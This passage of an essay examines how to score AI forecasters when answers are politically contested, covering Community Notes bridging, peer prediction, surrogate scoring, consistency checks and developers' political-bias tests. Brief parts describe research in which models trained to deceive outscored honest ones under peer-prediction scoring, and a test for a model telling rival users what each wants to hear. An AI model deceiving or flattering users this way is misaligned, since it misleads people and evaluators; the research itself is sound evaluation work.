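Published notes also tend to appear late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours after the post, by which time most reposting is over. R Street reports a median of about six hours to a verdict, which is shorter partly because a few very slow notes can raise an average without moving a median. Someone grading a model can wait, so the delay matters much less for an answer key than the missing verdicts do.

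### Grading a model with bridged labels

With the ten coders who split seven to three on every political claim, bridging would label the sixty neutral claims and leave the forty political ones blank. The model that always sided with the seven and the one that always sided with the three would then get about the same score. This is fairer than a key that favours the larger camp, but the test would no longer cover the claims that divide the camps.

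In Venezuela, both camps would probably accept that the electoral council declared Maduro the winner and that American forces later seized him. They would probably disagree about who got more votes and whether the raid was an invasion. Bridging would thus label many of the questions that a carefully written rule can already settle, but few of those that led evaluators to look for another method.

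An evaluator may leave fewer predictions ungraded than the publication rates for notes on X suggest. Raters there judge whether a note is helpful, so a true note can fail because it is badly written or because the post didn't need one. A panel with balanced numbers from each camp would probably agree more often if it were asked whether a claim was true.

X already grades AI models by bridged verdicts. Each AI writer's daily quota of notes depends on its hit rate. To calculate this rate, X subtracts the number of the writer's notes rated not helpful from the number rated helpful, then divides by the number that raters had a fair chance to judge. An undecided note does not count as a mistake, but it stays in the denominator. Under the formula that Miller and colleagues publish, an established writer with a hit rate of 27.2%, the publication rate for notes on scams, could submit up to 500 notes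 a day. One with a hit rate of 7.4%, the publication rate for notes on elections, could submit about 31. A model can therefore improve its grade by avoiding elections, even if its election notes are all correct.

### The Los Angeles ballot update

A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026 shows how one side may be able to block a correction. During the count, the Associated Press's automated feed updated some candidates' totals shortly before those of Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Someone took a screenshot, and posts spread claiming that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. McCullough's *No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (2026) reported that he had received 21,870. Lead Stories' *Ballot Drop Did NOT Give Spencer Pratt ZERO Out Of 24,000 Votes* (2026) quotes Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor in the Trump administration, who reviewed the county's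 records and wrote: "The claim is false. Each candidate received votes in every update."

In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies election rumours, found 60 notes on 29 posts that had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes debunked the claim and eight defended it. None of the 60 appeared. A tracking tool classified nearly all of them as having deadlocked raters rather than too few ratings. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement "can become a veto on a basic factcheck".

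She does not report how each camp rated the notes, and some raters may have rejected them for other reasons. But there were 51 attempts, many citing official results, so poor drafting is an unlikely explanation. The algorithm makes such a veto easy. In the example with a baseline of 0.3, camp B could block a note that everyone in camp A liked by keeping its own approval below 40%.

DiResta later built her own AI note writer and had the same problem. She writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that on intensely partisan subjects "even well-supported corrections often just don't appear".

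Under bridging, a party can therefore remove a fact from the answer key by persuading its supporters to deny it. An accurate model then loses only the chance to earn points for that fact. This is better than a soft label, under which the same denial would lower the model's score, but bridging also fails to penalize a model that repeats the denial.

Defenders can reply that the system is meant to leave doubtful cases open. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss good notes so that they would publish few bad ones, and "undecided" does not mean "false". The odds calculated earlier support this defence, because it is weak evidence against a claim when the camp it hurts rejects it. An evaluator could also use a named source, such as the county's records, whenever bridging gives no answer, and report those results separately. That seems sensible, but the evaluator could no longer claim that both camps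 accept the whole answer key.

Bridging may lead people to rate less along camp lines. Bertani and colleagues measured how closely contributors split into two opposing blocs, with 1 meaning a perfect division, and found that the score fell from 0.740 before the 2022 rule change to 0.649 after it. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% over the same period but followed camp lines less closely. The number of contributors was also growing, so the new rule may not be the cause, although the pattern held among people active both before and after the change.

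The original algorithm also had a safeguard against obstruction. It dropped raters who matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, then ran again without them. But it checked only notes that had received a verdict. If a camp blocked a note, the note stayed undecided, so its members' ratings of that note did not count against them.

### Errors that both camps share

Bridging protects an answer key against mistakes that only one camp makes, including the shared errors that cause Dawid and Skene's model to give wrong answers. It doesn't protect against false claims that both camps believe. For example, two parties that rely on their country's army for an account of a foreign war could agree on a casualty figure that is badly wrong. The calculation with A and B assumed that B rarely accepts a false claim that hurts it, and that assumption fails when a false claim flatters both camps.

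Requiring opposing sides to agree also cannot correct for issues that nobody raises. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on participation across languages, points out that bridging does not address bias by omission. An evaluator can avoid much of this bias by choosing the questions, whereas X depends on volunteers to notice a post.

Two findings make it reasonable to trust most labels that opposing sides accept. Shared errors were evidently rare in the vaccine notes, and in a 2021 study that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. These findings are weaker evidence for subjects on which the fact-checkers could be wrong too. There, an evaluator would have to correct the answer key later, as with any method that relies on people's judgment.

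### One axis for every country

The algorithm places everyone on a single line. In 2022 Twitter's staff had few ratings and found that a second axis barely improved the predictions. With far more data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second axis reduced prediction error by 6% and a third by only 0.3%. They interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

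Many unpublished notes divide raters on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding an axis to the model would not by itself get the unpublished notes published, because their quality term is low in both versions of the model. The designer would also have to decide whether a verdict needs agreement across both divisions, which would leave even more claims without a verdict, or across either one, which would give more claims a verdict on weaker evidence.

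Some evidence supports using one axis internationally. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), who compared 13 countries and found that X's axis lines up with independent measures of left and right. It seems to fit Greek politics less well. Notes in Greek are less divided than average on the first axis and much more divided on the second. They still appear about as often as other notes after adjusting for how few ratings they get. X has separate models for some groups of users, but none of them determined the outcome for any of the 149 Greek notes it published.

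Dividing a panel along the wrong axis can also make opposing sides appear to agree when they don't. Suppose an evaluator asks who won Venezuela's election and balances the panel between left and right. The evaluator would treat a left-wing Venezuelan and a right-wing one who both oppose Maduro as people who usually disagree, and would count their shared answer as bridged even if no government supporter accepted it.

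## The case for scoring without a verdict on the outcome

Bridging leaves many of the most divisive questions without a verdict, so forecasts on them go ungraded. Some economists and computer scientists argue that an evaluator can grade these forecasts anyway. Someone who knows a lot about an election can predict what other well-informed people will say about it, and will give probabilities that are consistent with one another. An evaluator can measure both the accuracy of those predictions and the consistency of the probabilities without ruling on who won.

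Researchers call the problem information elicitation without verification. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 solutions. They suit questions whose answers nobody can observe, such as what a rejected policy would have done, or whose answers will arrive decades too late. Lehmann calls the evidence that they work "sparse and weak", mainly because the formulas are too complicated for people to understand how to earn the reward. This complexity matters less for AI models, since a developer can train a model on a reward without explaining it.

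### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec published the best-known method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. The answer earns

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is geometric. The predictions earn a separate score for being close to the actual shares. An answer therefore does well when it turns out to be more common than people expected.

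Suppose 40% of respondents say that González got more votes than Maduro, and everyone had predicted that 25% would. The González answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and the Maduro answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The minority answer scores higher, which could never happen under a majority vote.

In Prelec's model, people expect to score highest by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's. Those who think González won expect that view to be more common than other respondents expect, so they expect its share of the answers to exceed the average prediction. The argument requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen since.

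Rival camps start from different beliefs, especially about each other. Suppose 60% of respondents belong to a camp that says Maduro won and 40% to a camp that says González won.

| Share the Maduro camp expects to say "Maduro" | Share the González camp expects to say "González" | Score for "Maduro" | Score for "González" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 65% | 95% | 0.95 | −0.27 |

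Each person gives the same answer about the election in both rows. The winning answer changes because the score favours whichever camp its opponents underestimate more.

The serum has also done poorly on nonpolitical questions. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) applied it to seven sets of answers on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices. Its scores generally did not rank people by their actual accuracy.

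### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method that asks respondents only for their own answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the method as rewarding a report according to how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer.

Suppose Ana and Ben each watch a vote count and are independently right 80% of the time, with yes and no equally likely beforehand. If Ana sees a yes, the chance that Ben also sees one is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The organiser therefore treats a "yes" from Ana as a forecast of 0.68 that Ben will say yes, and a "no" as a forecast of 0.32, then computes the Brier score against Ben's answer. If Ana has seen a yes and Ben is honest, she expects a score of 0.22 for saying yes and 0.35 for saying no, where lower is better.

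They can do better still by ignoring the count. If both always say yes, each gets (1 − 0.68)², or 0.10, every time, and neither can gain by answering differently. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people settled into dishonest patterns like this more often than into the honest one. Members of a political party can coordinate more easily than strangers because they already have a party line to follow.

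Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, which can be much smaller and which they call the expert, estimates how likely model B's answer is, both before and after reading model A's answer. Model A earns

log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer),

averaged over all the pairings. A good answer should help the expert anticipate what the others will say, including their mistakes.

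Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions with known answers, which they hid from the method. The correlation between a model's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge, which is probably the category most like "who won the election?", it was −0.56, so less accurate models tended to score higher. They suspect that the method resists deception better in scientific subjects because models' starting assumptions differ less there.

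The training results were more encouraging. A model trained to deceive recovered most of its lost accuracy when it was retrained on peer prediction scores, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. But in one test with four participants, when deceptive models made up at least half the group, they outscored the honest ones. The scoring was less vulnerable to deception when the expert was smaller.

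Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains close to the best strategy without a shared prior, if the pool is large and the disagreement within it is bounded. Honesty here means reporting what one believes, so a loyal party member who believes a false vote count is honest when reporting it. The theorem does not imply that scoring would correct the belief.

### A better-informed forecaster as the outcome

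Rewarding people for matching a single peer also encourages them to hide what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but writes "lynx", because a stranger is unlikely to know the species. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to solve this by replacing the single peer with a group. The organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups and pays them according to how close their group's median forecast is to another group's. Medians are usually more accurate than individual forecasts, so people have more reason to contribute what they know.

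Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people who each did ten forecasting tasks. Some had no incentive to be accurate, some earned money under a proper scoring rule, and some earned money for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Those predicting the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those without an incentive. Lehmann points out that this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters were a separate team. The superforecasters were also scored against real outcomes, which an evaluator cannot do when the outcome is contested.

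With two political camps, the median may just be the larger camp's answer. Suppose 60% of a large pool belongs to one camp, and an organiser draws two random groups of 101 people. Each group's median has about a 98% chance of being that camp's answer. People in the smaller camp then have a reason to report their opponents' answer instead of their own.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters learn from each other before one of them stands in for the outcome. Their market works like this:

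1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last forecaster's probability, r, takes the place of the outcome.
4. Earlier forecasters receive r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)), where q is their own forecast and q′ is the one before it.
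5. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

Someone who moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4.

The last forecaster has seen everything the earlier ones revealed, plus several pieces of later information, which would outweigh an early forecaster's attempt to mislead. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too little new information arrives after their forecasts to offset such an attempt. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and nobody earns anything, so Ana and Ben could no longer earn a reward by always saying yes.

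The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, share a prior, and hold pieces of evidence that are independent given the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and call for one. They acknowledge that the market has other equilibria, including one in which everyone swaps yes and no.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which forecasters split into two populations, and the last forecaster ignores the other population's reports and follows their own side's prior. Suppose 60% of forecasters would report 0.9 if they went last and the rest would report 0.1, whatever they had seen. The most profitable forecast is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. That forecast depends on who takes part in the market, and would be the same if every ballot had gone to the other candidate.

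### Correcting for a judge's known errors

Liu and Chen's own proposal, surrogate scoring, uses a judge who makes mistakes but adjusts the score for them. Let a be the chance that the judge wrongly says yes and b the chance that the judge wrongly says no. Let B₁ be the forecast's Brier score if the event happened and B₀ its score if the event did not. The corrected score is

after a yes: [(1 − a)B₁ − bB₀] / (1 − a − b)

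after a no: [(1 − b)B₀ − aB₁] / (1 − a − b).

A forecast of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04 if the true answer is yes (B₁) and 0.64 if it is no (B₀). Suppose the judge wrongly says yes in 10% of cases where the true answer is no, and wrongly says no in 30% of cases where it is yes. The corrected score is then (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64)/0.6 = −0.26 after the judge says yes, and (0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04)/0.6 = 0.74 after the judge says no.

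| | Chance of a yes (score −0.26) | Chance of a no (score 0.74) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | 70% | 30% | 0.04 |
| The event did not happen | 10% | 90% | 0.64 |

The average scores are exactly what a perfect judge would have given. A score below zero, though it looks odd, offsets the cases where the event happened but the judge wrongly said no.

The correction works only on average, and it adds noise. When the event happened, the corrected score for this forecast has a standard deviation of 0.46, so even the average over 100 such questions has a standard error of about 0.05. The noise grows as a + b approaches 1, where the judge's answers carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

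The correction may not change the score for a single election. Suppose an electoral commission declares the incumbent the winner in every election the incumbent wins and in 80% of those the incumbent loses. When it declares the incumbent the winner, a forecast that gave the incumbent a 0.8 chance of winning gets a corrected score of 0.04, the same as if the commission were always honest. The formula compensates for this in the rare elections where the commission declares that the incumbent lost, by giving the same forecast a score of 3.04.

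An evaluator also has to know a and b. Liu and Chen estimate them from how often one, two and three randomly chosen judges all say yes to the same question. Like Dawid and Skene's model, their method assumes that judges err independently and have the same error rates on every question, and it allows the same flipped solution. To rule that out, the evaluator needs to know from another source whether yes or no is the more common true answer across the whole set.

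On the seven sets of answers, the method estimated Brier scores with a mean squared error between 0.002 and 0.02. It detected that people judging art prices wrongly said yes more than half the time. It underestimated the error rates of people answering general-knowledge questions, giving 35% and 31% when the true rates were 49% and 45%. In a forecasting contest with more than 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical questions, the estimated scores were close to the real ones. This is good evidence that the method works when the judges' mistakes are not partisan.

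The one outside fact the evaluator needs may itself be politically disputed. Suppose 70% of a large pool of judges belong to camp A and 30% to camp B, and they disagree about 100 elections. Camp A says the incumbent won 60 of them. Camp B says the opposite about every election, so by its count incumbents won only 40. The judges' reports fit equally well whether A is right and the average judge errs 30% of the time, or B is right and the average judge errs 70% of the time. To choose between these accounts, the evaluator must know whether incumbents won most of the elections. The choice changes the scores. When a random judge reports that the incumbent won, a forecast of 0.8 gets −0.41 if A is right and 1.09 if B is right.

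AI judges would not necessarily make independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten language models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that all the models give the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor". No measure of agreement can detect such an error.

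### Forecasts that contradict each other

Consistency checks don't need anyone to judge the outcome, because they compare a model's forecasts only with each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the two probabilities can't both be right. Contradictions like this are common because evaluators usually ask each question separately.

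Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how serious a contradiction is by how much money someone could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. The paper uses ten checks, including these:

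- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
- The probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability of both.

The researchers tested eight language models of the time on questions with known answers, then compared the models' Brier scores with the size of their contradictions. The results varied widely between checks.

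| Check | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A high correlation means the models with fewer contradictions were also more accurate. Part of this correlation arises because better models tend to do better on both measures.

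Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger relationship among 15 newer models that forecast stock returns, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings by consistency and by Brier score. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so consistency separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did. Very simple consistency checks may no longer separate models clearly, since *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well on two of them.

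Despite these correlations, making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts improved on the targeted checks but not reliably on other checks or the Brier score. The reverse seems to work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study in which training a model on real outcomes reduced its contradictions without targeting them.

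A model can also pass with answers that are uninformative or confidently wrong. Answering 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is sure every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In the Venezuelan case, a model would get a perfect score if it gave Maduro a 95% chance of having won the most votes, rated it almost certain that the opposition's tally sheets were forged, and kept its other probabilities consistent with those. A model that gave González a 95% chance and kept its other probabilities consistent with that would also get a perfect score.

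The correlation with accuracy also cannot settle which of the two to believe. Researchers measured that correlation on questions whose outcomes they could look up, and they would need an agreed outcome to test whether it holds for disputed elections.

### Uses that survive a political dispute

Surrogate scoring remains useful when a judge's mistakes have nothing to do with politics. Paleka and colleagues had a program with internet access verify the answers to their news questions, and it was wrong less than 5% of the time in their tests. An evaluator could measure how often such a program misreads a date or a name on undisputed questions, then correct the scores. The evaluator would learn little from those error rates about how the program handles a disputed election, where the news reports themselves may be wrong.

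The method is also useful in research on whether scientific findings hold up. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to forecast whether thousands of social science claims would replicate. Other teams could repeat only about 250 studies, so the project chose surrogate scoring to reward forecasts on claims that nobody would test. Scientists may disagree about those claims, but they can at least compare the forecasts with results for the claims that were tested.

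Consistency checks can still find faults in forecasts about contested outcomes, because failing one counts against a model whichever camp is right. An evaluator could pose as a government supporter and ask a model for the chance that Maduro got the most votes, then pose as an opposition supporter in a separate conversation and ask for the chance that González did. If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the model may be telling each user what they want to hear. Such a test could plausibly find inconsistencies, because Andrews and Sarkar found that even a remark about a phone battery at 70% made one model's forecasts less consistent.

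Evaluators can also ask for conditional forecasts before a vote, then check whether the model's later forecasts are consistent with them. Suppose that in June a model gives González a 50% chance of getting the most votes, rising to 95% if the opposition posts tally sheets from 80% of polling stations that show him ahead. Both camps agree that the opposition posted such sheets, even though one calls them fake. If the model's forecast is still 50% in September, it should be able to cite other evidence for not raising it to 95%. But a model that predicted in June that any such sheets would probably be forged could leave its forecast unchanged and still be consistent.

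## The case for leaving contested questions out and grading conduct

Some evaluators would score accuracy only on questions where people have settled on an answer. On contested questions, they would grade a model's conduct by whether it reports that a dispute exists, cites the evidence, and treats the opposing sides alike. They can grade this without deciding which side is right, just as they can fault a model for making contradictory forecasts about an election whose result is disputed.

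Suppose a user asks who won in Venezuela. A good answer would mention that the electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing results by polling station, and that the opposition posted tally sheets favouring González. Both camps accept that both things happened, so they could agree that a model did badly if it omitted either, and the evaluator would not have to name a winner.

This division also keeps the accuracy score easy to interpret. A model marked wrong about a football result has made a mistake, but a model marked wrong about a contested election may only have disagreed with the evaluator. If the score averages both kinds of question, readers can't tell how many of the wrong marks are mistakes and how many are disagreements.

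### Screening out disputes in advance

Contested questions are easiest to remove before anyone forecasts them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes how the company FutureSearch did this with AI agents in the autumn of 2025. Starting from 2,500 news articles and notes on company revenues, the agents wrote 14,073 candidate questions, all due to resolve by the end of the year. Other agents rated each question's quality, its clarity, and the chance that an AI could resolve it. A question needed the top mark on all three to be kept. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine of the original candidates.

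An AI agent rated a question's clarity by guessing, without polling anyone, whether ten people who looked at the question and its source would "all broadly agree on the outcome". The top of the scale meant that "no two informed and well-intentioned people would reasonably disagree". That wording is awkward for politics, since each camp in a disputed election tends to doubt that the other is well-intentioned.

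Ten real readers would catch many disputes but not all. If a fifth of the population would reject the expected answer, a random group of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one such person. If one person in twenty would reject it, the chance falls to 40%. Ten readers from the same political camp might not notice a dispute at all.

The fall from 14,073 to 1,499 does not measure how common disputes are, because the agents also rejected trivial questions and questions whose source would be hard to find. The final set still included divisive subjects, with 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 on Iran's nuclear programme, though only 29 on elections and votes. One question was whether New Zealand would formally recognise a Palestinian state, and people can agree on whether that happened even if they disagree bitterly about Palestine.

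FutureSearch encouraged this kind of substitution in its instructions. Instead of a question about war between China and Taiwan, it suggested asking whether either side would fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. Screening therefore depends on the same careful drafting as fixed rules and has the same drawback, which is that the gradable question may not be the one people wanted answered.

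In January 2026 three AI agents resolved each question, and a fourth, running on a different model, handled the 131 questions where they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 questions chosen at random, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. The system had annulled one of the three questions that the expert would have annulled.

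From this sample the researchers estimated that 3.9% of their questions needed annulling and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. The 3.9% is (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), because they started by assuming every possible rate was equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one annulled question and one sound one to the sample. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions.

That comparison makes the AI system look slightly better than the evidence supports. The 95% interval for its annulment rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Separately, expert forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

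All three annulments came from missing data, and none from a political dispute. The US government shutdown stopped one source from collecting its figures, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the required data. The study is good evidence that AI agents can produce questions with usable answers, but it does not show how well they recognise questions that will divide political camps, or how well AI resolvers would handle disputed markets.

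The screened questions still separated strong models from weak ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in all 10,000 random resamplings of the questions. An evaluator who only wants to rank models by general forecasting skill can apparently leave out disputed questions.

### Annulling after the event

Any screening will miss some questions whose outcomes are later disputed. The evaluator can annul these questions, but this may bias the scores, because the chance of a dispute often depends on who wins.

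Let q be a forecaster's probability that the incumbent will win. Let d₁ be the chance of annulment if the incumbent wins, and d₀ the chance if the incumbent loses. Only the questions that survive affect the score, so the best forecast to report is

q(1 − d₁) / [q(1 − d₁) + (1 − q)(1 − d₀)].

Suppose half of all incumbent victories are disputed and their questions annulled, while everyone accepts opposition victories. A forecaster who gives the incumbent a 60% chance should report 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 0.43. A model that reports its actual estimate of 0.6 will look overconfident about incumbents, because many of the elections they won were dropped from the test. Screening questions in advance avoids this problem, since the evaluator decides which to exclude before anyone knows the result.

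### What exclusion does to a ranking

Leaving questions out can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a test has 100 questions and 10 turn out to be contested. Model A has an average score of 0.15 on the 90 settled questions and gives a probability of 0.5 on each contested one. Model B has an average score of 0.14 on the settled questions and gives 0.9 on each contested one.

| | 90 settled questions | All 100, judge rules "yes" on the contested ones | All 100, judge rules "no" on them |
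|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0.14 | 0.127 | 0.207 |

A scores 0.25 on every contested question, whatever the judge decides. B scores 0.01 if the judge says yes and 0.81 if the judge says no. Leaving out the contested questions puts B first and hides the risk B took on them.

If the judge's rulings on the ten contested questions are mixed, B comes out ahead over the full test only if at least six are "yes". Even two contested questions in the hundred could reverse the ranking, since B would fall behind A if both rulings went against it. Gaps of this size are realistic. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were 0.015 apart on FutureSearch's questions.

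An evaluator can exclude contested questions and still reveal the risk by publishing each model's best and worst possible scores over the whole test alongside its score on settled questions. A's best and worst scores are both 0.16, while B's are 0.127 and 0.207. Readers could then see that B makes bold forecasts on questions that divide the camps, but evaluators would need to examine its conduct to find out whether it had good grounds for them.

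### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests

Two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published tests for political bias in their models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair concern the same subject from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy, and may call for an essay, a funny story or an assessment of the evidence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses on three measures:

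- Even-handedness, which requires similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence for both sides. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives, meaning whether a response acknowledges the other side of the argument.
- Refusals to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 was among the models that acknowledged opposing views most often, but it did so in only 46% of its responses. A model can be even-handed without acknowledging opposing views, because it can write a one-sided persuasive essay for whichever side the user chooses.

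Anthropic used its own model to grade its own models, so it checked some of the grades with GPT-5, which agreed on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The AI grades are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong, because language models tend to share errors. The comparison between companies was also imperfect, because the Claude models ran with the standing instructions from Anthropic's app, which call for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no such instructions.

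Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The model had become more even-handed when users asked it to write humorous political stories or persuade them of a position.

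A month later Anthropic announced a score of 99% for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, criticizes the announcement for omitting the number of pairs, the grader's name and the margin of error. The site ran its own test of 36 pairs, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated two of the three models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A test this small cannot confirm the 99% figure, because a model that treats 92% of such pairs evenly would still get all 36 right about one time in twenty.

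OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One prompt on immigration includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and another includes "our country is being invaded". GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and checks for five faults: belittling the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

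The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier ones. All the models did well on neutral prompts and worse on charged ones, and strongly worded liberal prompts reduced their objectivity the most. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

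Both tests mainly concern policies and values. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, which is how a model would normally learn about a recent disputed election. An evaluator interested in contested outcomes would have to write new prompts.

### Handling contradictory evidence

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, studied a problem closer to that of a disputed count. They gave three models a passage about a political party's position on an issue and asked what the position was. The passages came from official voting guides to the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. The researchers then removed the evidence, made it vague, added a passage that contradicted it, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or replaced it with an opposing party's view.

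Three smaller AI models judged whether each answer was faithful to the evidence, impartial in tone and suitably confident. An answer lost marks for sounding certain when the evidence was missing or vague, and for hedging when the evidence was clear.

In the German tests, the models averaged 97% when the evidence was clear, 86% when it was absent, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. They scored 98% for impartiality but only 85% for confidence. They seldom took sides openly, and more often expressed more or less confidence than the evidence supported. A model that looks up a disputed election will find contradictory evidence, so a high score for impartiality gives little assurance about its answer. Peters and colleagues also found that mistakes varied with the party's name, which suggests that the models were filling gaps with prior assumptions about the party.

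The language of the question matters too. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten texts in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral on each topic in each language. The researchers treated the one-sided texts as the two ends of a scale and measured where the neutral ones fell between them.

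Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in that neutral point, mostly because its effect differed from topic to topic. The choice of model accounted for 12%. An evaluator who tested a model's account of the Venezuelan election only in English could therefore miss how it answers Venezuelans. But some of the effect may come from the particular translations, and only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The rest was among texts on the same topic from the same model in the same language, so one answer is a poor guide to how a model usually behaves. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this remaining variation to the wording of the request.

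They also had an AI judge compare 12,318 pairs of texts arguing opposite sides. It rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. When three judges rated the same pairs, the share rated even-handed ranged from about 86% to 97%. That spread is wider than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in Anthropic's test. A percentage for even-handedness therefore means little unless the evaluator names the judge, and percentages from different judges aren't comparable.

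### What the US government asks of vendors

Conduct of this kind is now a condition of selling language models to the US government. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out what federal agencies must require. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the memorandum (M-26-04) to carry out an order that President Trump signed in July 2025.

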